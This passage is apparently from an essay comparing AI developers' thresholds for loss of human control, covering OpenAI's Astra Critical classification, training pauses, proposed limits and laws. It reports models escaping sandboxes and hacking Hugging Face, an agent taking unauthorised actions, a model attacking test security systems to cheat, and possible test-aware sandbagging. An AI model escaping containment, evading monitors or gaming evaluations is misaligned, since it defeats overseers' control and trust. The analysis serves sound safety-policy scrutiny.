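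Google DeepMind's level for "stealth and situational awareness" comes closer to describing displacement. It concerns instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out how to achieve a goal. A model reaches this level if that ability lets it understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

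Anthropic's equivalent threshold also depends on how people use the model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

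OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian law. It has three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. A third-tier model could, for example, gain resources while people actively try to prevent it.

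| Company | Threshold | Main danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High cyber or biology | Misuse | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical cyber or biology | Misuse | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, tier 3 | Displacement | No release unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Misuse | A reasoned case for safety before external release |
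| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Displacement | Regular risk assessments, with extra monitoring if needed |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Misuse | Safeguards at least as strong as today's |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Displacement | Public reports on capabilities, propensities and monitoring |

The table classes OpenAI's cyber thresholds as misuse, but the company also warns that a model skilled at hacking and able to act independently for long periods might break through the systems that confine and monitor it.

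The displacement thresholds are vaguer than the misuse ones and tend to have milder consequences. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Google DeepMind labels a level "tracked" if the harm may be significant and "critical" if it may be severe. Among its risks from AI acting on its own, it labels only the thresholds for automated AI research "critical", while stealth is "tracked". Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's unilateral commitment at the sabotage threshold is to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring.

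Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also takes other companies' models into account. So what these companies will do when a model reaches a threshold depends on their competitors as well as on the model's ability.

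### Astra reaches the Critical level

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines.

That dispute had begun in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Critics said that under the framework, reaching this level triggered a requirement for safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. The critics' reading fits the text better. The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, while the list of required safeguards next to it includes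 protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI's exception would also be hard to apply to the models that hacked Hugging Face, since they reportedly worked by themselves for days.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, had come close to the next level, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

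OpenAI paused only the activities on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the others continue under closer monitoring. It gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. The revision of the framework was still to come.

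OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, during which Astra found and used two zero-days. In a separate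 expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra may have held back only because it recognised the test.

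Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads the word "halt". On one reading, a company can end the halt by specifying adequate safeguards. The rule then hardly requires a pause, since OpenAI published a list of new controls on the day it announced its suspicion about Astra. OpenAI's actual delays were longer than this minimum, and it says they were costly. But in its post, OpenAI treats the safeguards as good enough without stating a general Critical standard that an outsider could compare them with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

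OpenAI paused again later in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the pause followed an AI agent's escape from its training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. A kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

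According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had disclosed that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

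These pauses mostly followed actual break-outs, although the threshold also led to stricter controls on Astra and added to the delay. Waiting for incidents is tolerable only if people can recover from them.

### A limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers accept limits together. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should increase human power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

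Altman and Brockman propose two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. One is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the week before.

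The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a movable limit still restrains a company if moving it requires proof. But the proof has to satisfy someone other than the company. Astra shows why, since OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model, and approved its own safeguards.

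Comparing AI with people is attractive because displacement depends on relative power, but it doesn't give a fixed limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". But confidence can increase without good reason. And if people become more capable mainly by relying on AI, better AI would raise its own limit even as people became less able to manage without it.

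In 2023, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed that governments leave models below a significant capability threshold unregulated. The Decoder quotes their argument that the systems they feared would have "power beyond any technology yet created". The new threshold would instead restrain companies that are already building the most powerful systems.

### A speed limit instead of a ceiling

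On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for a speed limit on AI development. Landymore reports that Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. From then on, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

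A speed limit avoids the hardest question because people can agree that progress is too fast to handle without knowing which level of capability is dangerous. It also gives people time to discover abilities that they weren't looking for. But any specific limit would also be arbitrary. OpenAI took 25 days after its first public warning about Astra to conclude that the model was Critical, so a 14-day wait would have ended well before then. Like a restriction on computing power, a speed limit would only delay AI from reaching a dangerous level.

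### Definitions in law and politics

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats loss of control as one of four main risks and lets companies define their own tiers. Under the Code, OpenAI defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could happen with a single model, and people might contain it within a day. The legal thresholds for harm are also far below the displacement of humanity. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. These laws are useful for catching dangerous failures early, but they don't define a level at which humanity would lose control.

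Campaigners have proposed a much higher threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. This threshold would be a poor test for finished systems for the same reason as a strict definition of AGI, because a few odd gaps in a dangerous system's abilities would exempt it. But the ban covers development, so it would apply to a project that aimed at superintelligence long before the project succeeded.

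The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets a lower bar. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can match or exceed humans in most areas, work independently for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. This resembles Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The condition about escaping control ties the definition to the danger, but it also means that someone has to judge whether escape is plausible before they can classify a system as a superintelligence.

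The White House has used the word differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. According to TechSpot, the order's stated reason is that improving capabilities represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", and Trump had earlier complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

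The order applies the term "super intelligence" to all AI, so it doesn't define a level of capability. Taken literally, the term would include even a spam filter. If Congress adopted it and another law banned superintelligence, courts would have to decide whether the ban covered only dangerous systems or all AI.

On the same day, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

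The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to TechSpot, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Because the controls apply to frontier models in general, a company doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous before monitoring it, but the accord also doesn't specify when monitoring is no longer enough.

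### Is it wrong to choose the line?

None of these definitions passes all four tests for a principled threshold. The best-justified ones concern monitoring: Google DeepMind's stealth level, OpenAI's second tier for loss of control, and Altman and Brockman's first limit. Once monitoring fails, people can't trust a model's other test results, so the right response changes. But losing the ability to monitor a model isn't enough for displacement, and gradual disempowerment could happen even under perfect monitoring. These thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, since a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring.

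Other thresholds, such as 50 deaths, $1 billion or 14 days, are arbitrary cutoffs. Nobody claims that 49 deaths are acceptable or that a model becomes safe on the fifteenth day. Like a speed limit, a fixed number is still useful because it lets a company and an inspector agree on whether the company has complied.

Stipulating a threshold becomes a problem when a company can reinterpret it after reaching it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe dangerous abilities far more concretely than most definitions of superintelligence do, and the company classified Astra as Critical when it could have kept disputing the evidence. But words such as "sufficiently" and "halt" left it free to decide much of what to do next. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of that company's framework, finds a similar weakness in its reliance on internal judgement with limited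 external accountability. An arbitrary threshold that outsiders judge might restrain a company more than a well-reasoned one that the company applies to itself.
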